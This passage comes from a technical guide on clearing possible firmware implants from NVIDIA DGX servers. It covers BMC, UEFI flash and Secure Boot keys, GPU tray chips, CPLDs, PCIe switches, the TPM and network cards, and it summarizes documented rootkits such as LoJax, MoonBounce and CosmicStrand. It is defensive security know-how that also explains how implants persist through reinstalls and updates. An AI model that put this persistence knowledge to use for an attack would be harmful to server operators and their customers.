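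The survey suggests more BMCs are open to attack than operators had assumed. Of 125,430 management devices on the public internet, an attacker could easily exploit 2.0% without a password before Moore included the new flaws, and 22.9% after. For 130,448 devices on companies' internal networks, the share rose from 8.3% to 29.2%. These figures cover all kinds of servers and some other equipment, so they are not estimates for GPU servers.

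Moore's evidence of real attacks comes from earlier flaws. Besides iLOBleed, it includes CVE-2024-54085, which lets an attacker bypass the login in AMI's MegaRAC BMC software. In June 2025, CVE-2024-54085 became the first BMC flaw in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities.

In a cluster, hundreds of BMCs may share one management network, so it makes sense to isolate them before rewriting the first one. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* warns that in a GPU cloud, one compromised BMC could give an attacker a route to other machines. A freshly rewritten BMC could pick up a new implant from one that the operator hasn't rewritten yet. Moore recommends giving each BMC its own isolated network segment where possible.

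## Rewriting the UEFI flash and its stored settings

A UEFI update replaces the code that starts the server's CPUs but usually leaves the boot order, options and Secure Boot keys stored on the same flash chip unchanged. An operator who suspects the UEFI is compromised therefore has to rewrite the code and reset the settings, and NVIDIA provides a separate command for each. On a DGX H100/H200, both commands go through the BMC, so the operator should clean the BMC first.

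### What shares the chip

ESET's *LoJax* (2018), a report on malware that hid in this kind of chip, describes the chip's layout on Intel computers, where a short map called the flash descriptor divides it into regions. The DGX H100/H200 has Intel processors, so its layout is probably similar. The last two columns of the table are inferences from how updates and resets usually work.

| Area | What it holds | Normal UEFI update | Reset to defaults |
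|---|---|---|---|
| Flash descriptor | The position of each region and the rules for writing to it | Usually unchanged | Unchanged |
| Management Engine region | Firmware for a small controller in Intel's chipset | Depends on the vendor's package | Unchanged |
| Gigabit Ethernet region | Settings for a built-in network port, if the board has this type | Usually unchanged | Unchanged |
| BIOS region: code | The UEFI itself | Rewritten | Unchanged |
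| BIOS region: variable store | Boot order, options and Secure Boot keys | Usually kept | Partly or fully reset |

"BIOS" is the name of UEFI's predecessor, but vendors also use the name for UEFI. The code in the BIOS region consists of volumes, which resemble small file systems. Each volume contains files such as drivers and may have free space at the end.

The Management Engine runs its own code, separately from the CPUs. NVIDIA's July 2026 version table lists the UEFI but not the Management Engine. The UEFI package may include the Management Engine's firmware, or NVIDIA may not publish an update for it, so an operator who needs to rewrite that region of the flash has to ask NVIDIA.

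On AMD servers, a security processor inside the CPU starts before the main cores and usually reads its firmware from the flash chip that holds the UEFI. On Arm servers, the flash usually also holds one or more programs that run earlier in the boot than the UEFI. Because this code runs before the UEFI, an operator should check that the vendor's UEFI package includes it.

### Boot malware on the drive and in the flash

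Some malware that runs before the operating system starts is stored in a drive's EFI system partition, the small partition where the UEFI looks for a boot loader. Kaspersky notes that formatting the drive and reinstalling the operating system typically removes this malware.

The BlackLotus malware could take over the start-up of fully updated Windows computers with Secure Boot on, according to a report quoted in *BlackLotus Malware Hijacks Windows Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2023). Its code was in the system partition, though, so a full drive erase would remove it.

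A reinstall is less certain than an erase to remove such code, because some installers keep the existing partitions. A server can also have more than one system partition. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* includes a sample boot list for the DGX B300 in which two entries load the Linux boot loader from two different partitions. Erasing every drive removes the need to work out which partitions the UEFI might use.

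Malware in the flash chip survives all of this and can infect a clean installation the first time the server starts.

### LoJax, MoonBounce and CosmicStrand

Security companies have documented several cases of malware in the UEFI's flash. The three below all targeted Windows computers.

| | LoJax | MoonBounce | CosmicStrand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2018, by ESET | 2022, by Kaspersky | 2022, by Kaspersky |
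| Where the code was | A new driver in free space among the UEFI's files | An altered core component of the UEFI | An altered driver for starting older operating systems |
| What it would do after a reinstall | Write its files to the new Windows installation | Load malware into Windows's memory | Load malware into Windows's memory |
| How to remove it | Rewrite the flash or replace the motherboard | Write a clean firmware image | Rewrite the flash, or replace the motherboard and reinstall Windows |
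| Confirmed cases | At least one | One | A few, with no exact count |

**LoJax** came from a hacking group that ESET calls Sednit, also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear. Just before the UEFI chose a boot device, LoJax's malicious driver wrote two programs to the Windows drive and changed a Windows setting so that one of them would run. Reinstalling Windows would delete both programs, but the driver would write them again at the next boot.

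The attackers copied this idea from the anti-theft software LoJack, which many laptop makers built into their firmware so that it would survive a thief's reinstall. They used their version of LoJack's small Windows program mostly against government bodies in the Balkans and Central and Eastern Europe. ESET thinks most of the infected computers had only this program, which a reinstall would remove, and not the driver in the flash.

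The tool that installed the driver worked only on old computers or ones with badly configured flash protection. Intel's chipsets can block unauthorized writes to the BIOS region, but the UEFI has to turn the protection on. On a rented server, a customer with full control of the operating system may be able to write to an unprotected chip. ESET recommends CHIPSEC, an open-source tool that can check the configuration. A provider could run it on each server model before offering that model to customers.

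**MoonBounce** was harder to spot because the attackers altered an existing component instead of adding a new one. A list of the UEFI's files would have looked normal, so an examiner would have had to compare their contents with a clean copy. Kaspersky found that the infection left no trace on the hard drive. With medium to high confidence, Kaspersky attributes the malware to the Chinese-speaking hacking group APT41 or to attackers closely linked to it. Kaspersky could not determine how the attackers altered the flash, but thinks they did it remotely.

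**CosmicStrand** infected Gigabyte and ASUS motherboards with Intel's H81 chipset. According to Kaspersky's *CosmicStrand*, the known victims were private individuals in China, Vietnam, Iran and Russia, and attackers had apparently used the malware since late 2016, before ESET reported LoJax. The Chinese company Qihoo 360 had earlier suggested that one person may have bought an infected motherboard from a second-hand seller, but Kaspersky could not confirm this. Kaspersky advised a dealer in used motherboards to write the official firmware to every board on arrival. The same precaution makes sense for spare server boards.

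None of these reports describes an infected GPU server. The three pieces of malware would not work unchanged on a DGX running Linux, but their methods could be adapted to it. Known cases are rare. Dark Reading's *Rare 'CosmicStrand' UEFI Rootkit Swings into Cybercrime Orbit* mentions discoveries in 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2022. But most security products cannot inspect the flash, and ESET and Kaspersky both relied on special firmware scanners.

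### Why Secure Boot would not have stopped them

Secure Boot checks the signatures of programs from outside the flash chip, such as operating-system loaders and option ROMs. The flash holds both the keys and the code that performs the check. Secure Boot relies on this code being genuine, and ESET states that Secure Boot would not have protected against LoJax.

ESET's explanation is more convincing than Kaspersky's MoonBounce report, which gives turning Secure Boot on by default as an example of how vendors are countering such attacks. CosmicStrand's behavior supports ESET's explanation. CosmicStrand altered the Windows boot manager in memory, after the UEFI had loaded it but before it ran. The file on the drive was unchanged, so its signature would still have been valid. Secure Boot is still worth using, because it can stop an unsigned boot loader on the drive.

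Checking the flash itself requires hardware that the UEFI's code cannot alter. ESET gives the example of Intel Boot Guard, which has been available since 2013. With Boot Guard properly configured, the LoJax victim's computer would not have started. Kaspersky told a reader that the computer infected with MoonBounce did not support Boot Guard.

On the DGX H100/H200, the UEFI's ERoT should protect the code in this way. As with the BMC's settings, NVIDIA cannot sign the variable store in advance. An operator would need to ask NVIDIA whether the ERoT also checks the Management Engine region.

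### Which regions an update writes

NVIDIA's *Updating the BIOS on the Motherboard Tray* describes how to update only the UEFI of a DGX H100/H200 by choosing `HostBIOS_0` as the target. The update took 36 minutes in NVIDIA's example, which uses a 2023 package. NVIDIA lists eight minutes for the July 2026 version.

NVIDIA's instructions don't specify which regions the update writes. This matters because ESET advises that an update may remove LoJax if it rewrites the whole BIOS region. An update that replaced only the files that had changed could leave an extra driver in the free space. An operator investigating a suspected implant should therefore ask the vendor two questions:

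- Does the update rewrite all the UEFI code, including unused space?
- Does the package also rewrite the Management Engine region?

A routine update may leave the UEFI flash unwritten, because it can skip a UEFI that is already current, and new releases do not always contain a new UEFI version. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2*, from March 2026, lists no UEFI fixes, so installing that release on a server that was already up to date may not have changed the UEFI flash.

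If a server is strongly suspected of being compromised, a technician can use an external programmer to rewrite every region of the chip, as with the BMC, and then restore the data specific to that server. If no clean image is available, the remaining option is to replace the motherboard.

### Settings that survive an update

The variable store controls which operating system starts. NVIDIA's *SBIOS Settings* lists the boot order, network booting and the BMC's network settings among the things an administrator might change on a DGX H100/H200.

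NVIDIA's DGX B300 guide provides indirect evidence that these settings survive an update. If an operator changes a setting and then updates the UEFI, the server needs an additional power cycle to apply the change, so the update evidently does not discard it. According to the same guide, a changed boot order remains until someone changes it again or resets the UEFI.

The sample boot list in that guide has ten entries. Two point to boot-loader files on drives, and the other eight start the server over the network. Each drive entry contains only a file's location, so it remains after a drive erase but has no file to load. A network entry can do more harm if a previous user moved it to the top of the list, because the server would try the network before the newly installed drive. Anyone who controlled that network could then offer the server a different operating system, although Secure Boot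 would still check the first program.

Linux and Windows can both change UEFI variables while running. In version 1.05.03 of the DGX H100/H200's UEFI, NVIDIA added an option called `NvramVarsProtectionInOs` to prevent this. ("NVRAM" here means the variable store.) The option could limit what one customer leaves behind for the next, but it would probably also stop an installer from adding its boot entry. A provider could leave it off during installation and turn it on before handing over the server. A customer who can reach the UEFI's setup menu could turn it off.

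### Secure Boot keys as stored settings

Secure Boot relies on four sets of data in the variable store:

- The *Platform Key* authorizes changes to the key exchange keys.
- The *key exchange keys* (KEKs) authorize changes to the two lists below.
- The *allowed list* (db) identifies the signing keys and programs that the UEFI accepts.
- The *revoked list* (dbx) identifies those that it must reject.

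HPE notes that deleting the Platform Key disables Secure Boot. The server could then start a program that the lists do not allow. An operator can detect this by checking whether Secure Boot is on. An extra key in the allowed list is harder to notice because Secure Boot would still be on, and the UEFI would accept any boot loader signed with that key.

Linux can add another list of trusted keys, called "machine owner keys", to the variable store. The shim, the first part of the Linux boot loader, accepts programs signed with these keys. Reinstalling Linux replaces the shim but does not normally remove the keys.

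A UEFI update can change the stored keys. In NVIDIA's July 2026 release, version 1.8.0 of the DGX H100/H200's UEFI added Microsoft's 2023 KEK, signed with NVIDIA's Platform Key. NVIDIA made the same change on the DGX B200. It probably did so because older Microsoft certificates expired in June 2026, as Dell describes in its guidance for PowerEdge servers. Microsoft needs a current KEK on each server to authorize later changes to the allowed and revoked lists.

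NVIDIA's wording suggests that the update adds a key and leaves the others in place. If so, any key a previous user added would still be there. The update might also fail to add the key on some servers. NVIDIA documents how owners of a DGX H100/H200 can change the Platform Key, and a server with a different Platform Key may not accept a KEK that NVIDIA signed.

Other vendors handle the same change differently:

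- On two of its server models, Intel requires the operator to remove the old keys with an option called UpdateNvram when updating the UEFI. The option does not work through the BMC's web page. Two servers could therefore run the same UEFI version with different keys, depending on how the operator installed it.
- Dell states that the operating system primarily manages the change on the Windows servers its guidance covers. The operator Dell has in mind runs a script, restarts the server, updates the UEFI, restarts again and then checks that the new certificates are present.

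Dell's last step is useful on any server, because the UEFI's version number does not show which keys are in the variable store. An operator looking for an unwanted key should compare the complete lists with the vendor's defaults, since finding the new Microsoft key shows only that the update worked.

### Loading defaults and clearing CMOS

Loading the defaults from the UEFI's setup menu normally resets the options in that menu. It may not reset the Secure Boot keys, since many UEFIs have a separate command to restore the factory keys. On HPE servers, for example, Ironic resets the UEFI settings and the Secure Boot keys in separate steps. HPE also lets an administrator lock a server's asset tag, an inventory label, so that restoring the defaults does not erase it.

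"Clearing CMOS" is meant to reset the UEFI's settings and does not replace its code. The term comes from older computers, which kept their settings in a small battery-powered memory. Removing the battery erased them. Modern servers keep most settings in flash, which needs no battery, so removing the battery may reset little more than the clock. Many boards also have a jumper, a small connector that a technician moves to request a reset. On many of these boards, the UEFI's own code then restores the defaults, so a compromised UEFI could skip this step.

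On the DGX H100/H200, an operator can clear the variable store through the BMC, starting with BMC release 23.09.20. NVIDIA's DGX B300 guide gives the command, `ClearNVRAM`, and describes the result as a reset to factory defaults. The guide does not mention the Secure Boot keys, so the operator should check them afterward.

The BMC may also hold copies of the settings. On the DGX B300, an operator can send the BMC "future" UEFI settings, which take effect after a power cycle. A release note in NVIDIA's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 26.2.1* mentions the UEFI storing its settings in the BMC on that older system. A copy left in the BMC could undo the reset at the next start.

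For these reasons, the order of the work matters. A cautious sequence for a DGX H100/H200 is:

1. Rewrite and reset the BMC, so that it does not supply old UEFI settings.
2. Force an update of the UEFI and power-cycle the server. The backup image needs rewriting too.
3. Clear the variable store. Doing this after the update prevents malicious UEFI code from restoring the old settings. The factory keys normally come with the UEFI image, so the new image should also supply the 2023 KEK.
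4. Power-cycle the server again, then compare the settings, boot list and Secure Boot keys with the expected values.
5. Install the latest revoked list. The factory version may be older than the one the reset removed, and the UEFI could then accept boot loaders with known flaws.
6. Turn on any protections that are off by default, such as the limits on the host's access to the BMC and to the variable store. If the operating system still needs to add a boot entry, leave the variable-store protection until after installation.

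## Rewriting GPUs, switches, CPLDs and other board chips

Two firmware packages, one for the GPU tray and one for the motherboard tray, cover most of the remaining chips on the DGX H100/H200's main boards. Routine updates often don't rewrite these chips, because their firmware versions seldom change and the BMC skips any component that already has the packaged version. Neither package replaces the settings in the GPUs' InfoROMs, and NVIDIA gives no instructions for rewriting the identity data in the FRU memory.

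### What the GPU tray package writes

A GPU tray update has a single target, `HGX_0`. It covers the VBIOS chips, NVSwitches, retimers, ERoTs, HMC, FPGA and PCIe switch, which are all the listed stores on the tray except the 12 InfoROMs. According to the April 2024 edition of NVIDIA's update guide (NVIDIA, 2024), an operator cannot update a GPU on its own and has to flash the whole tray.

Even so, flashing the whole tray may not rewrite every chip in it. NVIDIA released a new GPU tray package in March 2026, and its July notes list no GPU tray fixes. The November instructions use the same package as the July ones, and its file name suggests it dates from October 2025. An operator who installed that package in July has nothing newer to install in November, so an implant that did not change the version number would survive a routine update.

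A forced update should solve this problem, but NVIDIA describes ForceUpdate as a BMC setting and does not confirm that it applies to every chip on the GPU tray. The operator should check the update log for skipped components.

The VBIOS is especially easy to miss. NVIDIA warns that any GPU activity can block its update, including running `nvidia-smi`, the standard command for checking a GPU's status. Monitoring software often queries the GPUs continually, so the operator has to stop it as well as users' jobs, then check the version on all eight GPUs after the update.

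The server also has to be on, even though the BMC delivers the update. Dell notes that on its H100 servers, the update may fail its inventory check if the power is off. For the GB200, NVIDIA tells the operator to let the operating system finish loading before updating the VBIOS.

A DGX B200 with a very old VBIOS may need two GPU tray packages. NVIDIA changed the VBIOS's data structures between versions, so updating directly to the latest version might fail, and the operator has to install an intermediate version first. A script that sends only the latest package could leave the original VBIOS in place.

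### Backup copies and activation on the GPU tray

The GPU tray normally makes its own background copy, but the operator has to request one for the BMC and the UEFI. To confirm the tray's copy, NVIDIA's procedure checks for the status "Completed" only on the ERoT that protects the HMC. The tray has 14 more ERoTs, so a careful operator would query those as well.

A forced rewrite of the GPU tray's active image may leave an old backup in place if both have the same version number. NVIDIA warns that on the DGX B200, the background copy for the BMC and UEFI fails if both images already have the same version, and the GPU tray might follow a similar rule.

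NVIDIA's 2024 guide describes updating the BMC and UEFI a second time with the force option so that both copies are current. A second forced update after a restart might do the same for the GPU tray, but NVIDIA does not document this use.

A system power cycle activates updated firmware on most of the GPU tray. The tray's 15 ERoTs may need a mains power cut, because NVIDIA lists ERoTs among the parts that do and makes no exception for those on the tray. Cutting mains power activates every updated component.

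A remote substitute for that power cut can fail. A Dell defect notice, copied on BugZero, describes two NVSwitches and an NVLink management adapter that stayed on their previous firmware after a "virtual" power cycle, though a physical one worked. Dell attributed the failure to a limitation in iDRAC, its BMC, and recommended a different remote command. The notice lists two NVSwitches and the H100's tray has four, so the affected tray was probably newer.

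### The HMC and the risk from the host BMC

The HMC is probably the most useful place on the tray for an implant, because it manages the other chips there and probably carries out their updates. If it does carry out the updates, a compromised HMC could skip a write and report success, as a compromised BMC could.

CVE-2024-0114, which NVIDIA disclosed in early 2025, let someone with administrator rights on the BMC gain administrator rights on the HMC of an eight-GPU Hopper board, the kind used in the DGX H100/H200. If an attacker controlled the BMC before the fix, the HMC could still be compromised after the BMC alone is rewritten.

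The factory reset described earlier may not clear the HMC's settings. NVIDIA's 2024 guide called the procedure "Performing a Factory Reset" and said that it reset the system's firmware to default values, but the instructions did not mention the HMC. The contents page of NVIDIA's current *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* uses a narrower name, "Performing a BMC Factory Reset". An operator who needs to clear the HMC's settings should ask NVIDIA for a procedure.

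NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2024-0141 at the same time, a VBIOS flaw that let someone using a GPU put it into a bad state. This could stop the GPU from working, but the flaw did not by itself let the attacker install code.

Release notes are often less specific. NVIDIA reports "security updates" for the B200's GPU tray in July 2026, and its *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.05.1* reports that a GPU tray release resolved vulnerabilities. Neither summary names the chips involved, so an operator can't use it to rule out a flaw in a particular chip.

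There is no well-known case of an implant in an NVSwitch or in a data-center GPU's VBIOS. Few people outside NVIDIA have the means to inspect this firmware, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that no implants exist.

### VBIOS, InfoROM and GPU modes

The VBIOS is code, while the InfoROM mostly contains data, such as the GPU's serial number, memory error history and some of its settings. The GPU tray update rewrites the VBIOS, but NVIDIA notes that it does not rewrite the InfoROM.

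The InfoROM records which parts of the GPU's memory have failed, so overwriting it with a standard image could make the GPU use faulty memory again.

Several GPU modes also outlast a user's job. The entries below for how long each one lasts reflect how data-center GPUs generally work.

| Item | What it does | After a restart | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBIOS | Starts the GPU | Remains | GPU tray update |
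| InfoROM records | Identify the GPU and list its memory errors | Remain | The GPU and its driver |
| ECC mode | Turns memory error correction on or off | Remains | `nvidia-smi`, followed by a reset |
| MIG mode | Allows one GPU to work as several smaller ones | Remains on an A100, but should end on an H100 or H200 | `nvidia-smi` |
| Confidential-computing mode | Isolates and encrypts work on the GPU | Remains | A separate NVIDIA tool, followed by a reset |

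The A100 stores its MIG mode in the InfoROM, but the H100's generation keeps the mode only while the driver stays loaded. NVIDIA's statement that a DGX OS reimage leaves MIG settings unchanged therefore fits the A100 better, although software on an H100 server can turn MIG back on at each boot.

ECC needs more attention between users because if one user turns it off, the next user's calculations could contain memory errors that the GPU would otherwise have corrected. A script should check both the current and pending modes in `nvidia-smi`, since ECC can be on now but set to turn off at the next reset.

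None of these modes installs code. A reinstall that replaces the driver and its GSP firmware does not reset the ECC mode. Setting every mode explicitly after the final restart is safest.

### Where the motherboard chips keep their code

The motherboard tray package contains firmware for six kinds of parts besides the BMC and UEFI. The TPM's firmware comes in the component package. The memory types in the table are inferences from how such parts usually work.

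| Part | Where its code or data is | What writes it | Package | What activates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ERoTs | Inside the chip | BMC | Motherboard tray | Mains power cut |
| Motherboard CPLD | Inside the chip | BMC | Motherboard tray | Mains power cut |
| Midplane CPLD | Inside the chip | BMC | Motherboard tray | Mains power cut |
| Two PCIe switches | Attached flash | BMC | Motherboard tray | System power cycle |
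| Two PCIe retimers | Attached EEPROM | BMC | Motherboard tray | System power cycle |
| Six power supplies | Inside each supply | BMC | Motherboard tray | Not stated, but a mains power cut should work |
| TPM | Inside the chip | Probably the UEFI, during a reboot | Component package | Reboot |
| FRU memory | EEPROM | Possibly the BMC | None documented | Not applicable |

The host may also be able to reach these chips. Makers of PCIe switches often supply tools that run on the host, and the BMC's in-band channel can give the host access to chips on the board's internal connections. NVIDIA doesn't document how much of this access a DGX allows. Since BMC release 24.01.05, an administrator can limit the host's commands on that channel or hide the channel completely, and either setting reduces what one user can change before the next user gets the server.

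#### How rarely the versions change

NVIDIA's April 2024 guide and its July 2026 release list these versions:

| Part | April 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Motherboard ERoTs | 04.0026 | 04.0058 |
| Motherboard CPLD | 0.2.1.8 | 0.2.1.9 |
| Midplane CPLD | 0.2.1.1 | 0.2.1.3 |
| Motherboard PCIe switches | 0.0.7 and 1.0.7 | 0.0.7 and 1.0.7 |
| Motherboard retimers | 2.07.19 | 2.07.19 |
| GPU tray PCIe switch | 1.7.5F | 1.9.5F |
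| GPU tray retimers | 2.07.20 | 2.7.20 |

The firmware versions of the motherboard's PCIe switches and all ten retimers did not change in more than two years. The GPU tray retimers' version is written in two ways, but both appear to mean the same number. An operator could have installed every NVIDIA release in that period without rewriting any of these 12 chips. The motherboard ERoTs and both CPLDs received new versions, but NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.2* shows that they already had the July 2026 versions in December 2025.

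#### When "successful" may not mean rewritten

NVIDIA's *Updating the CPLDs on the Motherboard Tray* includes a sample update that reports success after eight seconds, but the July release lists an update time of more than 18 minutes for the same part. In the 2024 guide, a power supply update takes eight seconds in the example and about two minutes in the release table.

The chips in the examples most likely already had the packaged version, so the BMC skipped the write and still reported success. The tool may instead have stopped tracking the update too early. In either case, an operator who saves only the final message has little evidence that the chips were rewritten. A very short update is a reason to check the log and try again with the force option.

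### CPLDs: a circuit instead of a program

Unlike a processor, which reads and carries out instructions, a CPLD has a stored configuration that determines how its logic cells connect. A new configuration therefore turns the chip into a different circuit.

Ordinary malware can't run on a CPLD, because the chip has no operating system and very little memory. An attacker could still configure the chip with a malicious circuit, which would be hard to find because there are no files to scan and many CPLDs have a setting that blocks reading the configuration back.

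The CPLD controls power and resets, so a malicious configuration could stop the server from starting or restart it at a chosen moment. On some boards, CPLDs also control whether a flash chip accepts writes. NVIDIA doesn't publish the wiring of the DGX, so it isn't clear whether the DGX's CPLDs could interfere with an ERoT.

CPLDs can do more than manage power. In version 26.05.1 of the DGX B300's firmware, NVIDIA enabled the system's CPLDs to detect and log internal CPU errors.

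An operator can update the DGX H100/H200's two CPLDs separately, as `CPLDMB_0` and `CPLDMID_0`, or together with the rest of the motherboard tray. A CPLD loads its stored configuration when it receives power. It stays powered while the server is off but plugged in, so an update takes effect only after mains power is cut and restored.

The closest well-known case is Thrangrycat, a flaw that Red Balloon Security disclosed in 2019 in the FPGA that checked the start-up code of many Cisco network devices. The FPGA loaded its circuit from a flash chip that an attacker with full control of the device could rewrite. A changed circuit could disable the check and block later repairs, and it would survive restarts. Thrangrycat was a demonstration by researchers, and no comparable implant in a server's CPLD is publicly well known.

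On the DGX's GPU tray, an ERoT should stop the FPGA from loading an altered circuit. NVIDIA lists no ERoT for the two CPLDs.

### PCIe switches and retimers

A PCIe switch could be a valuable place for an implant, because data for several devices passes through it. Malicious firmware there might be able to read or change whatever part of that data the chip's processor can reach. A retimer also handles every bit on its link, but its processor does a much narrower job, so an attacker could more realistically use a compromised retimer to interrupt or corrupt the link than to run complex malware.

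The motherboard's two PCIe switches are Broadcom PEX89072 chips. Their version numbers, 0.0.7 and 1.0.7, differ in the first digit, so each switch probably has its own image. The two retimers are Astera Labs PT5161L chips. An operator who updates them individually has to repeat the procedure for each chip, according to NVIDIA's *Updating the PCIe Retimers on the Motherboard Tray*. A script that targets only `PCIeRetimer_0` would leave the second retimer's firmware unchanged.

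Retimer updates may differ between servers with the same GPUs. NVIDIA's GPU tray package for the DGX includes the retimer firmware. According to Supermicro's *Is there a way to update the GPU FW on multiple SYS-821GE-TNHR systems?*, operators update the retimers in an eight-GPU H100 server separately from the GPUs. One retimer takes a different firmware file from the other seven.

Supermicro's instructions are also easy to misread. The heading lists six retimers, but the command below it lists seven device numbers, and the command for the last retimer has no number. An operator should confirm the numbering with Supermicro, then check that all eight retimers received the right file.

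NVIDIA's July 2026 highlights list no security fixes for PCIe switches or retimers, and there is no well-known public case of an implant in either. It is still reasonable to include both in a forced rewrite, because routine updates leave their firmware unchanged for years.

### Power supplies

To update the power supplies individually, the operator has to repeat the command for `PSU_0` through `PSU_5`.

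The six power supplies may not all have the same maker. NVIDIA's 2024 guide listed only a Delta model. The July 2026 table adds a LiteOn model, with a version number but no update time. The missing time could mean that the package contains no LiteOn image, or only that NVIDIA did not time the update. An operator with LiteOn supplies can run `show_version` with the package to see whether it lists an image for them.

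A compromised power supply could shut the server down or report false readings, but it has no direct access to the server's memory or network. There is no well-known public case of an implant in a server power supply. A technician can swap a supply in minutes, so replacing it is often easier than investigating it. An implant would move with the part, so a supply from another server needs a forced firmware update on arrival.

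### ERoTs and the TPM

#### ERoTs

No other chip in NVIDIA's listing checks an ERoT, so the ERoT has to rely on its own unalterable code, which should check the rest of its firmware at start-up. An implant that defeated this check would be unusually serious, because the ERoT could then approve altered firmware for another component. No such implant is publicly well known.

An ERoT update can also fail for ordinary reasons. NVIDIA's 2024 guide shows an update to the BMC's ERoT failing with an error at 98% and recommends retrying. The operator should confirm the new version after the mains power cut.

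#### The TPM

In NVIDIA's procedure for updating the TPM, the operator first checks in the UEFI setup menu that the TPM is on. The remaining steps and the component package are the same as for a staged drive update. Updating the motherboard tray does not update the TPM.

A TPM's version number can be hard to interpret because the July table lists four versions (15.21, 15.23, 15.24 and 15.25) but not which machines should have each. The operator may need to compare the TPM with others of the same model.

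Updating a TPM's firmware does not normally delete its keys. For example, the ROCA flaw of 2017 caused certain Infineon chips, including many TPMs, to generate weak keys. New firmware fixed key generation, but the weak keys remained until their owners replaced them.

Before a server goes to a new user, the operator should also clear the TPM, which removes the previous owner's keys and most of the data the owner stored in it. Some data that the server's firmware created can remain. Clearing the TPM can make encrypted drives unreadable if their keys depend on it, so anyone who needs the data on those drives has to save a recovery key first.

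### FRU memory

The FRU memory normally holds only identity data, such as part and serial numbers, so the main risk is that this data is false. An operator could attach a cleaning record to the wrong server if a serial number had been changed.

The field-replaceable unit (FRU) data can change, though NVIDIA documents no procedure for updating it. The H100's FRU version was 0.6 in April 2024 and 0.7 in July 2026, so NVIDIA either has a way to update the data or wrote the newer version to machines at the factory. Standard management tools can also edit FRU data on many servers.

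An operator can compare the FRU data with the part labels and purchase records. If they don't match, NVIDIA would have to supply the correct data or replace the part.

### NVLink switch trays in rack-scale systems

The switch trays in a GB200 rack need their own cleaning procedure. NVIDIA's *Upgrading System Firmware*, part of the manual for the trays' operating system, NVOS, divides the firmware into bundles and says that firmware updates are "not done every release". A rack can therefore have current NVOS and old code in its CPLDs.

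| Component | What contains its update | How NVOS installs it |
|---|---|---|
| BMC, FPGA and ERoTs | BMC bundle | Sends the image to the tray's BMC |
| CPLDs | CPLD bundle | Uses a driver in NVOS |
| UEFI | BIOS bundle | Uses ONIE's firmware update mode |
| Switch chips | NVOS image | Updates them automatically by default |
| Optical transceivers | Separate firmware file | Writes and resets each transceiver |

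The last column comes partly from NVIDIA's list of error messages, which shows what each installer needs to work. All these routes start in NVOS, so a compromised NVOS could interfere with any of them. NVIDIA's normal sequence installs NVOS last. If a tray may be compromised, it makes sense to install a clean copy first as well, so that trusted software carries out the firmware updates.

Updating one CPLD updates all four on the tray. With nine switch trays, a GB200 rack has 36 of these CPLDs, and the operator has to run the update on every tray.

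NVOS normally installs the switch chip firmware that comes with it, but an administrator can import another file and select it as the source instead. NVOS then installs that version automatically. An operator should check that the source is set to "default", because an imported file could otherwise take precedence over the firmware in a fresh NVOS image.

An update may also write firmware to only a few components. In NVIDIA's sample results for the BMC bundle, only the BMC and one ERoT entry show a completed update. The FPGA and five other ERoT entries show "current", which probably means that the tool skipped them. Some NVOS commands have a `force` option, but NVIDIA describes it only as forcing the reboot after an NVOS installation, so it might not rewrite firmware whose version already matches.

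The normal bundles do not include firmware for the tray's solid-state drive (SSD), and the example packages for the GB200 contain no SSD image. NVIDIA's *NVLink Switch SSD Firmware Update Customer Guide* describes a fix for drives that stop responding, which operators install through the NVOS update mechanism.

There is no well-known public case of an implant in an NVLink switch tray. Thrangrycat is still a relevant warning because it affected network equipment whose owners could update the operating system without repairing the chip underneath.

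### Parts without an update tool

On the DGX H100/H200, the parts without a documented rewrite procedure are the InfoROMs, the FRU memory, the memory modules' EEPROMs and any storage in the fans and voltage regulators.

A GB200 compute tray has more gaps, with 16 of its 33 entries still lacking a package version after an update with both of NVIDIA's example packages. Some of these parts, such as the network cards, have separate firmware files. The listing also gives no package version for four of the five CPLDs (72 CPLDs across 18 trays), the four GPU InfoROMs or the PCIe switch's configuration. NVIDIA may have images for them outside these packages.

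Even when a procedure exists, an operator may be unable to get the firmware image. In *NVOS upgrade guide requires CPLD update*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the operator of a different NVIDIA switch could not find the CPLD firmware that the upgrade guide required. For individual GPU cards, Dell tells customers to search by model and says the firmware will appear "if available". It is worth asking for these images before buying a server, when the vendor has more reason to provide them.

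Some of these parts store only settings, but settings can still be useful to an attacker. BadRAM, published in December 2024, altered the data in a memory module's EEPROM so that the module reported twice its real size. This bypassed memory protections on certain AMD processors. The attack usually required physical access, but on some modules software could change the EEPROM. The DGX H100/H200 has Intel processors, so the same attack would not directly apply to it.

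In 2023, the PMFault paper showed that software could reach the voltage regulators on a Supermicro server through its management connections and permanently damage the CPU by raising its voltage. The paper did not demonstrate a persistent implant. Limiting the host's access to the BMC also closes one route to the regulators.

Memory-module EEPROMs are the easiest of these parts to check, because software can usually read them. Modules of the same model should have nearly identical contents apart from their serial numbers and production details, so an altered one should stand out, and a technician can replace it. Voltage regulators are harder to check and replace, because their settings may not be readable and they are usually soldered to the board. If an operator has good reason to suspect a regulator and the vendor can't supply a way to check it, the remaining choice is to replace the whole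 board.

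## Rewriting network cards, DPUs and option ROMs

Updating the firmware on the ConnectX-7 adapters in a DGX H100/H200 replaces the main firmware and almost certainly the option ROMs. The update keeps the card's addresses, probably keeps its stored settings, and may leave the previous firmware image in the flash. A BlueField DPU takes more work because it has its own operating system, BMC and recovery images, and reimaging the host doesn't change any of them.

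### What a ConnectX card stores

The flash of a ConnectX card holds the main firmware, which the card runs, and two option ROMs, which the server's CPUs run. One is for PXE (NVIDIA calls it FlexBoot) and the other is a UEFI driver.

| Contents | What it does | Normal update on the DGX's cluster adapters | How to replace or reset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main firmware | Runs the card | New image written to one of two locations | Forced update, restart, then a second forced update (inferred) |
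| PXE and UEFI option ROMs | Start the server over the network | Replaced along with the main firmware (inferred) | The same signed image |
| Stored configuration | Sets the link type, virtual devices and other options | Unchanged (inferred) | `mlxconfig reset`, then a reboot |
| Network addresses | Identify the card on the network | Unchanged | `flint sg` |
| Product data | Part number, serial number and a short vendor text | Unchanged | No ordinary command on these cards |

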